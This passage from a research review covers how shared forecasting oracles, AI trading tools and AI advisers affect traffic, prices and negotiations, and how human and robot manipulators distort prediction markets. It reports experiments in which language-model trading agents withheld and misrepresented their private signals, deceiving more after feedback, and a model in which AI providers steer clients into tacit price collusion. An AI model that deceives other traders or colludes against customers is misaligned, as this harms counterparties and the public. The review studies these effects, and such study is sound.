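| Back road (first stage) | 7.5, plus 10 per thousand drivers |
| Bridge (second stage) | 13⅓ per thousand drivers |
| Tunnel (second stage) | 20, whatever the traffic |
| Bypass (whole journey) | 10 per thousand drivers |

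An app's 3,250 users know the back road, the bridge and the bypass. Another 1,000 drivers know the main road, the tunnel and the bypass. In equilibrium, 750 app users take the back road and the bridge, 2,500 take the bypass, and the other drivers use the main road and the tunnel. Every journey takes 25 minutes.

The app then tells its users about the main road. They stop using the back road, and 1,500 of them take the main road and the bridge. The extra traffic on the main road pushes the other 1,000 drivers onto the bypass, which now carries 2,750 cars. Every journey takes 27.5 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching to another route they know. The app users would have been better off if none of them had learned about the main road, although each of them is right to use it.

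Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a road network is immune to the paradox, whatever the travel times, if and only if it is a chain of sections in which every route through a section includes a stretch of road that no other route uses. Few real networks are so simple. In a network that isn't such a chain, some combination of travel times would cause the paradox, but the theorem doesn't establish how common such combinations are, so it can't be used to estimate how often real navigation apps slow their own users down.

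Standard theory also leaves open how people respond to advice. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that when there are very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, correlated equilibria are the same as Nash equilibria. Taken literally, this means route recommendations cannot change traffic at all. Google Maps and Waze clearly change it, so models in which every driver works out the equilibrium leave out much of an oracle's influence.

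### Prices that pass on an AI's analysis

In markets, users see each other's actions through the price. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) examines what happens to that price as more investors adopt an AI that is better at analysing public records. All investors can read these records, and each also has a private clue, such as a supplier's remark about orders. Random buying and selling keeps the price from fully revealing the clues.

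When the AI analyzes the records better, the clue adds less to an investor's forecast. An investor's position changes with the clue in proportion to the clue's weight in the forecast, divided by the remaining variance of the payoff. Suppose an investor's estimate of a company's sales and the clue's error each have a variance of 1, and unforeseeable events add another 1 to the variance of the payoff. The clue's weight is then 1/2 and the remaining variance is 1.5, so the response is 1/3. If a better AI halves the initial variance of the sales estimate, the weight falls to 1/3 and the remaining variance to 1.33, so the response falls to 1/4. This simple version ignores what the investor learns from the price. When investors trade less on their clues, random orders hide more of what they know.

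The same trades also make the price reflect the AI's analysis, so people with weaker tools can use it. Shimao divides what a limited observer learns from the price into two parts: news that even the best analysis of public records would miss, and analysis that the observer couldn't do alone. In a numerical example with normally distributed signals, the first part shrinks by about 13% as advanced AI spreads, but the observer learns about 36% more from the price in total.

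Shimao also let neural networks learn from market data and trade. As adoption rose, the forecasting benefit of seeing the price grew by 12.4% for a limited observer and shrank by 6.8% for an advanced one. The benefit of upgrading to the stronger AI fell by 44% (more than half in the numerical example), because the price already contained much of the information the upgrade would have provided. Investors who never upgraded caused much of the additional loss of private information by retraining their old models on the new prices. These figures are averages over three runs after six rounds of retraining. The networks kept changing with fresh data, so the percentages describe only one stage.

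Two tests outside simulated markets support separate steps of the argument. In the first, which used 58,807 quarterly results from US companies, adding the share price and related market data reduced a simple model's squared forecasting error by 0.60% and a richer model's by 0.14%. In the second, Shimao gave two language models the same anonymous company data and a made-up private estimate of earnings, then varied the estimate. Across 50 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol changed its forecast about 6% less than the older GPT-5.2 when both also had past share returns. Without those returns, the gap was about half as large. But the two models differ in many ways, and neither was trading, so the test cannot show that newer models make prices less informative.

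Shimao's result implies that the price reveals somewhat less of a firm's valuable secret, and that more people depend on the advanced AI's reading of public records. Shimao assumes that those records are genuine. If a rival planted a false one and the AI treated it as genuine, the error could spread through the price to people who had never seen the record.

### Agreement, crowding and collusion

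Rivals who act alike after consulting the same oracle may be doing nothing wrong. If two retailers both order more coats, they may have received the same correct forecast that demand will rise. They are crowding if together they order so many that both have to sell at a loss. If the oracle leads both to keep prices high when each would otherwise undercut the other, the result is tacit collusion, in which competitors restrain competition without an explicit agreement. Users have a reason to want a different oracle if theirs causes crowding, which hurts them, but not if it causes collusion, which benefits them at their customers' expense.

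Using one algorithm for every decision is therefore not harmful in itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a single system combining many different algorithms can do at least as well as using them separately, and often better. Their argument is a good answer to worries about shared errors, but it is less help with crowded roads, where even a perfect system causes trouble if it sends everyone the same way. How long crowding lasts depends on the market. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a simulation of AI agents choosing freight carriers, the agents agree overwhelmingly on the first day, but whether they keep agreeing depends on how prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices.

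*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses how shared advice could lead to collusion. In its model, a few AI providers each advise many clients, who follow the advice and meet at random to play a game with two or more roles. Each provider tries to maximise its own clients' average payoff. If every provider advises clients in only one role, such as buyers but never sellers, the possible equilibria are the same as without providers. Shared advice can change the outcome of a single round only if some provider advises more than one side of the same encounter.

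The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, recast here as a choice of prices by two competing shops. If both charge high prices, each falls 2 short of its best possible payoff. If both charge low prices, each falls 4 short. If only one charges a high price, it falls 5 short and its rival gets the best payoff. A shop acting alone does better with a low price, whatever its rival charges.

Now suppose one provider advises 90% of the shops in each role and a smaller one advises the rest. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other. If it tells them all to charge high prices while the small provider's clients undercut them, its clients fall 2.3 short on average, compared with 4 if it tells them to charge low prices. The large provider therefore recommends high prices. The small provider tells its clients to undercut, and they fall only 0.4 short. The large provider's clients do worse than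 the small provider's in this game, but better in a game that rewards being in the majority.

When the game is repeated, providers can cooperate even if none of them dominates. Shaki and colleagues consider any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each provider more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They prove that if all providers care enough about the future, they have strategies that come as close as they like to those payoffs and form an approximate equilibrium, in which no provider can gain more than a small, chosen amount by changing its own strategy.

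Providers see what clients do but not who advised them, so it is hard to know whom to punish. In the proof, providers take turns under review. The provider under review follows the agreed pattern but makes occasional test moves at secret, random times. Everyone knows its share of clients, and so knows how far it could shift overall behaviour by itself. A larger shift must involve another provider, so the review moves on. If smaller departures from the pattern happen too often, the provider under review must be responsible, and the others punish it for a set period.

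The theorem shows only that such cooperation is possible. It covers a wide range of outcomes, and real providers may not know each other's market shares or may not try to maximize their clients' average payoff. Shaki and colleagues note that today's AI models are typically meant to help each user individually, which in the price example would mean telling every shop to undercut. The result also depends on clients following the advice they get. Studies find that people often follow AI advice against their own judgement, but a shop could reduce its shortfall from 2.3 to 0.4 by ignoring the large provider and cutting its price.

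## Laboratory experiments with manipulators, human and AI

Theory does not settle how far a manipulator can move an actual price, or how far people who rely on the price will follow it. Experimenters can measure both because they set the asset's true value and know every trader's clue. In most of these studies, people trade in a double auction, where they post offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks) and accept each other's offers. Bids and asks count as reports here, as trades do.

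### Bonuses that changed little

In a 2006 experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter, people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders learned one amount it would not pay and the other half learned another, so the two clues together revealed the amount it would pay. The experimenters also paid some traders a bonus that depended on the median price. These traders bid higher, as expected, but the market stayed as accurate as before. Deck and colleagues explain that the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it.

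It is less clear how much accuracy the manipulators could have destroyed. Deck and colleagues describe markets of this design as successful at identifying the payment, but Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, point out that these markets did not pool all the traders' information even without manipulators.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added outside observers who watched the prices and earned a fixed sum for correctly guessing whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a clue that was right two thirds of the time. The manipulators shared a target value, unrelated to the true one, and earned a bonus that grew with the proportion of observers who guessed it. They tried to move prices, but Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' guesses became less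 accurate.

In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses. Each also had a reason to leave the manipulation to the others, because a manipulator who did nothing still collected the bonus if someone else moved the price.

### A manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favor the manipulator. In their market, a share paid 100 if an event called Black occurred and 0 if the equally likely event White did. Eight traders each had a clue that was right two thirds of the time. Each clue doubles or halves the odds of Black, so five clues for Black and three for White make its chance 80%. Each trader began every three-minute round with 300 units of play money, worth $1.50. Forecasters watched all the bids, asks and trades, then divided 100 units between Black and White. Their payments worked like a proper scoring rule, so the division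 showed how confident they were.

The manipulator knew which event would occur and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong event, not on trading profits or losses. The manipulator earned $6.25 a round if the forecasters split their units evenly and $12.50 if they put everything on the wrong event. Everybody knew that a manipulator might be present, but traders and forecasters did not know when one was.

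Deck and colleagues ran one session of 20 rounds without manipulators, another without manipulators in which the traders had 50% more money, and a third with a manipulator in 16 of the 20 rounds. The correlation between the average price and the value justified by all eight clues was 0.69 in the first session, 0.59 in the second and close to zero in the third (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none). In the third session, the forecasters' investments were no longer related to the clues either. Among forecasters with no earlier experience, investments had a correlation of −0.51 with the truth, so they would have done better by ignoring the market.

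The bids and asks told more than the prices did. The table gives averages over the rounds.

| | Share worth 0 | Share worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Price, no manipulator | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| Price, manipulator present | 55.0 | 59.2 |
| Bids minus asks, no manipulator | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| Bids minus asks, manipulator present | −4.0 | −1.9 |

With a manipulator present, the difference between the two prices was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in the balance of bids and asks was still statistically significant, though it was based on only eight rounds for each event. The balance held up better because manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and asks. The most successful forecasters responded to this balance, while the least successful followed the price. Reading the balance took some skill, because asks outnumbered bids on average even when the share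 was worth 100. A forecaster had to recognise a small surplus of asks as a fairly good sign.

Manipulators could earn money without pushing the price to the wrong side of 50. In one round, the manipulator took part in 82% of trades by accepting other people's bids and asks, and the price stayed flat. The manipulator would earn about $6.25 from this if the forecasters then had no reason to prefer either event.

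The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, although they weren't paid for these profits. Deck and colleagues find this worrying, because the fear of losses is supposed to deter manipulation. But these manipulators knew the true event, which helps in trading, so the result doesn't show that a manipulator without that knowledge would break even.

### A robot that buys early and sells late

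Veiga and Vorsatz (2010), in *Information aggregation in experimental asset markets in the presence of a manipulator*, tested a robot manipulator that had no information about the asset's value and no outside stake. In 36 sessions, groups of 12 students traded an asset worth 125, 375 or 525 units. In twelve of the sessions, four students knew the exact value, and six of those twelve included the robot. In the other 24, either six or all twelve students learned one value that the asset did not have. Early in each round, the robot bought ten shares, whatever the price, by repeatedly raising the best bid by up to 20 units. It later sold them along with four shares of its own. The students knew that an uninformed robot was trading but not how it worked. An earlier version of the paper, *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (2008), describes the design.

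The robot raised the average price only when the asset was worth 125 and four students knew this. Other traders apparently mistook its purchases for an insider's only when they knew that real insiders were present. The robot never significantly changed the last price of a round. It still earned more than the average trader, at the expense of the uninformed students and some of the partly informed ones.

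An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Price Manipulation in an Experimental Asset Market* (2009), found a more lasting effect. The asset had either a high or a low value, and three of the twelve traders knew which. When the value was low, the robot raised even the last price. Some uninformed traders took its purchases as a sign of inside knowledge and bid the price up further. The insiders knew the value was low but could not push the price back down, because the rules forbade them to sell shares they did not own.

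### Why the results differ

Deck and colleagues' manipulators succeeded partly because one person held the extra money and didn't care about losing it. More money in the market does not by itself explain their success, because prices stayed informative in the session with richer traders and no manipulator. The manipulator had half as much money as the eight traders combined, so could keep trading against them while they acted separately, each with $1.50 and a single unreliable clue. Nobody else would share the manipulator's reward, so the manipulator wasn't tempted to leave the work to others.

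The traders also differed in what they knew about the manipulator's aim. In the 2006 experiment, the bonus gave manipulators a reason to want a high price, so other traders could discount suspiciously high bids. Deck and colleagues' manipulator wanted the forecasters to be wrong, which meant steering them away from the true event, whether Black or White. A trader who didn't know the event couldn't tell which way to correct the price. This fits Hanson and Oprea's model, in which only the unexpected part of a manipulator's trading moves the price.

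The two experiments may disagree partly because they measured harm differently. Oprea and colleagues asked observers to guess either 0 or 100. If manipulation lowered a price from 90 to 60, an observer might still guess 100, and the guess would look as good as before. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, the same change would have led a forecaster to invest more cautiously, and the data would show it. So manipulators in the earlier experiment could have made observers less confident without changing their guesses.

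Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, found that forecasters did worse with a summary of prices than with the full sequence of bids, asks and trades. An operator who publishes only the latest price hides the information that remained most reliable under manipulation in Deck and colleagues' market.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment tested them separately. Deck and colleagues gave their manipulators money, knowledge and freedom from losses together. The manipulators had also been among the better earners on an earlier day of trading, while their opponents were beginners. Each treatment had only one session, so the same eight traders took part in all 16 rounds with a manipulator, and peculiarities of that group could account for some of the effect. Veiga and Vorsatz ran 36 sessions, which makes their evidence firmer,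 but their manipulator was much weaker.

The stakes were small in all these markets. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, a forecaster who put every unit on the right event earned about 69 cents more in a round than one who split the units evenly. Larger stakes might make forecasters more careful, but they would also give a manipulator more reason to try. The artificial clues were free and came with a stated reliability, and nobody could look for more information or join the market after noticing a false price. The experiments therefore test whether existing traders can undo a manipulation, but not Hanson and Oprea's argument that manipulators make research more rewarding.

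### The cost of suspicion

Users who fear manipulation may reject an oracle's answer even when it is sound. Choo and colleagues measured this in 14 sessions of 14 markets each. Each of three possible states of the world had its own security, which paid 10 units if that state was true and nothing otherwise. Eight traders formed two groups of four. Each group learned that one state was false, and the two clues together identified the true state. Four managers saw the prices of all the trades, but not the open bids and asks, and then voted on a policy.

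If the managers chose the policy that suited the true state, each gained 400 units. If they chose a wrong policy, each lost 400, and if they kept the status quo, each gained 100. A manager who thinks a policy is right with probability p therefore expects to gain 400p − 400(1 − p) from it, which is more than 100 only if p is above 62.5%.

In about half the markets, two traders in the same group were manipulators. They received 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state that their group knew to be false. Suppose the true state is Y, and the manipulators' group knows that X is false while the other group knows that Z is false. The manipulators buy X as if it were valuable. The two honest traders in their group know X is worthless and are not fooled, but the four traders in the other group cannot distinguish strong demand for X from strong demand for Y. Choo and colleagues' analysis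 therefore predicts that manipulators can make X look as likely as Y but not more likely. In practice, X usually stayed cheaper than Y.

In seven sessions the experimenters announced whether each market had manipulators. In the other seven, everyone except the manipulators knew only that there was a 50% chance.

| | No manipulators, announced | No manipulators, unannounced | Manipulators, announced | Manipulators, unannounced |
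|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price belonged to the true state | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Average payoff from always following it | 343 | 374 | about 200 | about 143 |
| Average payoff from the votes cast | 312 | 237 | 78 | 78 |

The second column shows how much managers lost through distrust alone. There were no manipulators in these markets and the highest price was almost always right, but managers who weren't sure of this gave up 37% of what they could have earned. Their caution wasn't justified even though they couldn't tell sound markets from manipulated ones with certainty, because following the highest price across all the unannounced markets would have paid 242 units on average, compared with 100 for the status quo.

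When manipulators were present, the managers' votes earned less than the status quo. Fear of loss can explain why a manager would choose the status quo, but not why 30% of votes in the announced markets went to a policy that was wrong according to the prices. The prices also gave some indication of how reliable they were. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was right in 25 of 28 manipulated markets. But in five of the 14 sessions, the manipulated markets were so misleading that the status quo would have paid more than following the market blindly.

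The manipulators got the policy they wanted in only about a fifth of their markets. More often they benefited by preventing the right policy, which the managers adopted in 59% of manipulated markets when the manipulators were announced and 43% when they were unannounced. Similarly, firm A in the two-firm example gains if B merely loses confidence and stays out of the market. This suggests that a rival who can make others believe someone is manipulating an oracle may not have to manipulate it.

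Accuracy alone may not restore trust. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which some participants had reasons to mislead the rest. Markets pooled information better than group discussions, but participants and outside observers trusted the discussions more.

### Markets of AI agents

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, replaced human traders with language models. Three agents took turns to trade with an automated market maker on a yes-or-no question that their signals, taken together, would settle. Galanis chose questions for which rational traders should end up pooling everything they know. Whenever the price leaves the answer open, at least one trader has information that gives a reason to trade. (Alice and Bob's question about whether their coin tosses differ fails this condition, because each of them alone is content with 50%.)

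The experiment combined four levels of difficulty, three market lengths and three starting prices, with or without public comments, and with instructions either to consider only the current trade or to maximise profit over all remaining rounds. Twelve teams drawn from eight models played 1,772 markets. The median market probability of the right answer was close to 100% in the two easier settings, 73% in the hard setting and 50% in the hardest, where it gave no information about the answer.

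The hardest setting is a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people see everyone's face but their own and must work out from the others' behavior whether theirs is dirty. This requires reasoning about what others know about what others know. Most people manage no more than two steps of this reasoning, and the agents seemed to reach a similar limit. Some markets also ended up almost certain of the wrong answer, which the medians don't show. Teams of more capable models had fewer such markets.

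Strategic instructions, public comments and longer trading had no detectable effect on accuracy. The starting price, which Galanis set at 30%, 50% or 70% to imitate a manipulated price, mattered only in the hardest setting. The agents therefore corrected a false price only when they could work out the answer. This is a mild test of manipulation, because nobody pushed the price back after the agents corrected it.

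Galanis also looked for withholding and lying by comparing the agents' public comments with the private notes each agent wrote for its own later use. In 99% of markets, the public comments were on average much shorter than the notes and had little in common with them. This is weak evidence of concealment, because working notes are often longer than announcements. Another AI provided a better measure by judging how much each comment revealed about the agent's signal. The agents revealed little at first and more in rounds 3, 6 and 9. This pattern doesn't fit a plan to be honest once lying no longer helps them, because in nine-round markets the agents revealed more at rounds 3 and 6 and then went back to concealing. They also didn't reveal more at their own last trade when it came before the final round. Galanis concludes that the agents didn't plan ahead, which may also be why instructions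 to be strategic changed nothing.

In a further 1,728 markets, the agents received a summary of what had affected accuracy and profits in the earlier ones. Their forecasts did not improve, and they withheld more information and deceived more. Operators therefore may not be able to rely on experience to teach AI traders to share information.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models pooled information more often than the earlier models in the three easier settings. In the hardest setting they failed about as often, but more of the failures ended near 50% and fewer in confident errors. This helps anyone who acts on the price, because they can tell from a forecast of 50% that the market has no answer. Newer models have appeared since and may reason further.

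None of the agents had an outside stake. They concealed their signals to protect trading profits, so the experiment can't show how an agent would behave if its owner wanted a competitor to believe something false. An experiment closer to Deck and colleagues' design would give one agent a third of the money and reward it for others' mistakes.

### A confidential model between two negotiators

Two people with opposed interests may also tell an AI things they would not tell each other. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested GPT-4.1 as a mediator between the buyer and the seller of a web domain. The 344 participants, recruited online, negotiated in pairs by text chat, and 319 of them reached an agreement. In the control group, this agreement was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately about its interests and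 proposed a new agreement, which replaced the first only if both sides accepted.

The timing is meant to make honesty safe. A buyer with an urgent product launch will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and the seller may admit to wanting a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment with a similar pattern. Suppliers who knew which location a buyer would prefer recommended it 42% of the time before an auction, when doing so could increase competition, and 94% of the time after winning.

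Pairs adopted the model's proposal 87% of the time. Participants who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11) and thought the outcome was fairer. Earlier software for improving finished agreements did much worse. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal ended up with a better one. That system relied on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and the two sides had to reopen talks to change anything.

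The 87% is good evidence that the model found terms both sides were willing to accept. The satisfaction scores are harder to interpret, because the control group got neither an interview nor a second offer, and some people may have liked the extra attention. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which the pairs' own agreements almost never contained.

The experiment gave participants little reason to deceive the mediator. The instructions told them that they were not competing with the other side for their bonus and should consider only their own benefits. Commercial rivals often compete, and the right to refuse a proposal protects them only from ending up worse off than under the first deal. Suppose that delaying the handover of a domain would save the seller $500 and cost the buyer $100. A mediator who splits the gain equally would have the seller pay the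 buyer $300, so that each gains $200. If the buyer claims that the delay would cost $450, the mediator sets the payment at $475. The seller still gains $25 and has reason to accept, while the buyer gains $375. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't rule out that one side misled the mediator. A seller who knows the splitting rule can also work out from the payment that the buyer claimed a cost of $450.

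## Field evidence from live prediction markets

To measure manipulation on a live market, researchers have to find out what the price would have been without it, because nobody knows the correct price. Suppose someone buys heavily and a candidate's price is 5 points higher a week later. The purchases may have raised it, but so may good news, or the buyer may have picked a candidate who was already gaining. If researchers choose at random which markets' prices to push up, push down or leave alone, news and trends affect the three groups equally on average. Any lasting difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the pushes.

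### Random pushes on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a field experiment on Manifold, a site where users create markets on topics such as politics, AI and sport. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They placed one bet large enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in each market of the first group, and one large enough to lower it by 5 points in each market of the second. They placed no bets in the third group, which served as a control. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

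| Time after the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 60-day gap runs from about 3 to 8 points. By day 60, 46 of the markets had settled, which usually takes a price to 0% or 100% regardless of earlier trading. In the other 771, the gap was 5.9 points. Upward pushes may have persisted more than downward ones. After 60 days, the lowered markets were on average only 1.2 points below the control group, which could be due to chance.

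One push therefore left a price about 2.8 points off after two months. If the original price was right, an error of that size adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score, so it would not show up in the site's accuracy record. The error matters more to a user whose decision depends on whether the forecast is above or below a threshold.

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and in most of them nobody had traded in the previous 24 hours. Users bet with Mana, a currency they could not cash out but could donate to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana to move, so moving a market never cost them more than about $2.

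The next table gives the share of the push that remained after a week in different kinds of market.

| Trait | Markets with the trait | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Someone traded in the last 24 hours | 49% | 81% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 53% | 77% |
| Many traders | 67% | 83% |
| High total volume | 69% | 81% |
| Many comments | 69% | 84% |

All the differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi expected, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. They did not assign these traits at random, so busy markets may be harder to move for some other reason, such as covering questions with more news. The Metaculus result, though uncertain, is the most relevant to a shared oracle, because traders who can look up a second forecast have less reason to rely on the price, while users who all depend on one oracle have nothing to compare it with.

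In late 2024 Manifold introduced a second currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of the new markets. They pushed each price up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, and had no control group. The raised markets stayed above the lowered ones on all six days with complete data, though the gap narrowed. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, but the new markets were also busier. Among markets with a trade in the last 24 hours, about 57% of the push remained in the dollar markets and 49% in the Mana markets, so there is no sign that dollars made manipulation harder.

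### Why a small push can last

A false price can last even if no trader believes it. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with eleven traders whose beliefs about an event ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. An outsider's bet moved the price from 50% to 55%, and the traders then adjusted their own bets one at a time. A trader who put the chance at 53%, for example, would switch from betting on the event to betting against it. But the price recovered only about 40% of the way. Each trader had limited money and disliked risk, so none would bet enough to restore the old price, and the outsider's bet stayed in the market and kept pushing the price up.

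In other versions of the simulation, the price recovered further when there were more traders or when they agreed more closely about the event, and less when they treated the price as evidence. Simulated traders who didn't treat the price as evidence still left about 60% of the push in place, close to the 56% that remained on Manifold after 60 days. The experiment therefore can't show whether Manifold's users believed the false prices or just didn't bet enough to correct them.

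Correcting a small error also earns little. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule with b at 100, moving a price back to a correct 50% earns an expected $51 from 90% but only about 50 cents from 55%. Correcting the larger error earns about a hundred times as much, though the error is only eight times as large. Manifold uses a different pricing formula, but its reward also grows faster than the error. A 5-point move also looks like a response to ordinary news, while a 40-point jump with no news looks suspicious. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes may have lasted because the resulting prices looked plausible, but they did not vary the size of the push within an experiment, so this remains a conjecture.

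The researchers think their results understate the danger, because they bet only once in each market and a real manipulator could bet repeatedly in varying amounts. The effect in the largest markets is less clear. More traders should speed up the correction, but moving the price by 5 points costs far more there, so reversing the move also takes more money, and other traders may think that whoever made it was better informed.

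### Bets on horses and on the Iowa market

Two earlier field experiments found that manipulation wore off quickly. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks, cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse he bet on with another that had started at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money from other people, but the net effect was close to zero. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and their effect vanished within about 20 minutes.

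Racetrack odds depend on each horse's share of the money, so a cancelled bet no longer affects them directly. Any remaining change comes from other bettors who reacted to it. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place, so they measured the bet's own weight as well as other people's reactions. The two results are compatible because a bet may distort a price while it stays in the market even if it persuades hardly anyone. Camerer's explanation changed between the working paper and the published article. In the working paper, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. In the published article, Camerer suggests that some had and others had not, and that their reactions roughly offset each other.

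For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made random investments in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, during the 2000 US presidential election. Their trades made up about 2% of all trading. They sometimes traded in only one of the exchange's two markets tied to the candidates' vote shares, using the other as a control, and sometimes traded in both. Prices moved sharply at first but typically returned to their earlier level within a few hours.

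The Iowa experiment consisted of only 15 bets. That is enough to show that most of a large price change disappears quickly, but too few to rule out a small change that lasts for weeks. If Rasooly and Rozzi had used 15 markets instead of 817, the standard error of their 60-day gap would have been about 10 points, nearly twice the gap, so they could not have distinguished the gap from chance.

### Attempts without a control group

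Rhode and Strumpf also studied two sudden falls in the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election on the betting site TradeSports in 2004. On 15 October the price dropped from 54 to 10 within about three minutes. TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the fall, and a commentator accused the seller of trying to help Bush's opponent, John Kerry. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a 13-point fall on 13 September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover. The price recovered sooner from the larger fall, as one would expect if traders do more to correct bigger errors, but two episodes are too few to establish a pattern.

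The October seller spent about $20,000 and would have lost more than a tenth of it by buying the shares back immediately. But the price drop received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement cost $200,000. If the seller wanted publicity, the trades may have been a bargain even though the false price lasted only minutes.

Election betting in New York between 1880 and 1944 provides a longer record. Party officials bet openly on their own candidates, and newspapers printed the odds almost daily before elections. In 1916 people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars. Each side often accused the other of placing bets, sometimes fictitious ones, to make its own candidate look stronger. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices moved with these alleged attacks and returned to near their old levels within days.

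Other researchers have examined an attempt to manipulate markets on the 1999 Berlin state election and an apparent attempt during the 2012 US presidential election. Rasooly and Rozzi, who cite both, point out that historical cases clearly show that people try to manipulate markets, but rarely show whether they succeed, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the attempt. If a candidate's price rises after suspicious purchases and then falls, traders may have corrected a false price, or the candidate's chances may have fallen.

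Motive is also hard to establish from trades alone. Someone who bets a large sum on a losing candidate may have wanted to make the candidate look strong, or may have expected the candidate to win. The historical record probably also overstates how often manipulation fails. A 44-point drop that reverses in minutes gets into the newspapers, but nobody would have noticed pushes like Rasooly and Rozzi's if they had not published them.

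### Moving the settlement

The manipulators in these cases changed a price and hoped that people would believe it. A user can also profit by changing the event itself, as the trader who sets off a bank run does, or by changing the settlement, which is the measurement or ruling that decides which side of a bet collects. If the settlement is changed, bettors who relied on the earlier price lose even if it was an honest forecast.

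Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong evidence of this on the betting site Polymarket. In February 2026 the site launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. At first a single reading at the end settled each contract. The reading came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. (The cryptocurrency industry calls such a service an oracle too, although it reports what has happened and forecasts nothing.)

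A trader who holds the contract can therefore buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to change the result. In a typical period, people traded about 105,000 of these $1 contracts, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. But Bitcoin typically moved by less than 0.07% in five minutes, so a small price move at the right moment could be enough.

After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract was close to even odds, and so easiest to tip. In those cases, about a quarter of the last-moment price change reversed within ten seconds of settlement, compared with a tenth in other cases. Traders acting on real news would have had no reason to concentrate on close contracts, and the price change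 would not have reversed.

Dai and colleagues classed a period as manipulated if the final imbalance was at least 16 times that period's usual level. A tenth of the periods in the first two months met this threshold. They then looked at contracts whose prices implied at least a 90% chance for one side shortly before settlement.

| Settlement rule and dates in 2026 | Underdog's wins in normal periods | Underdog's wins after a large push in its favour |
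|---|---|---|
| Single reading, February to April | 1.0% | 34% |
| Single reading, May to August | 0.7% | 27% |
| 60-second average, August to October | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Any large order against the favourite would overturn some results, whatever the motive. The last row is better evidence of manipulation, because large late orders still occurred but no longer helped the underdog. Polymarket had begun to settle on an average price in August 2026, a few weeks after press reports of the study's first version. Suppose Bitcoin is $20 below its starting price, and a trader pushes it up by $30 for the last ten seconds. A single reading at the end puts it $10 above the start, and the trader wins. In a 60-second average, the push adds only a sixth of $30, or $5, so the result is $15 below the start. To win, the trader would need to push the price up by at least $120 for those ten seconds.

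After the change, the extra imbalance in the last ten seconds fell from 30% to 13% and was no longer concentrated in close contracts. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had switched to spreading their orders over the whole minute. A longer contract also seems to reduce manipulation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which also originally settled on a single reading, raised the final imbalance by only about 7%, with no detectable bounce afterwards.

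Dai and colleagues also considered whether the late orders came from dealers protecting against losses on contracts they had sold. Such dealers would normally buy Bitcoin gradually as their exposure grew, but the buying came in one burst at the end. Small movements in Bitcoin also barely change the contract's value when one side already has a 90% chance of winning, so a dealer has little to protect against.

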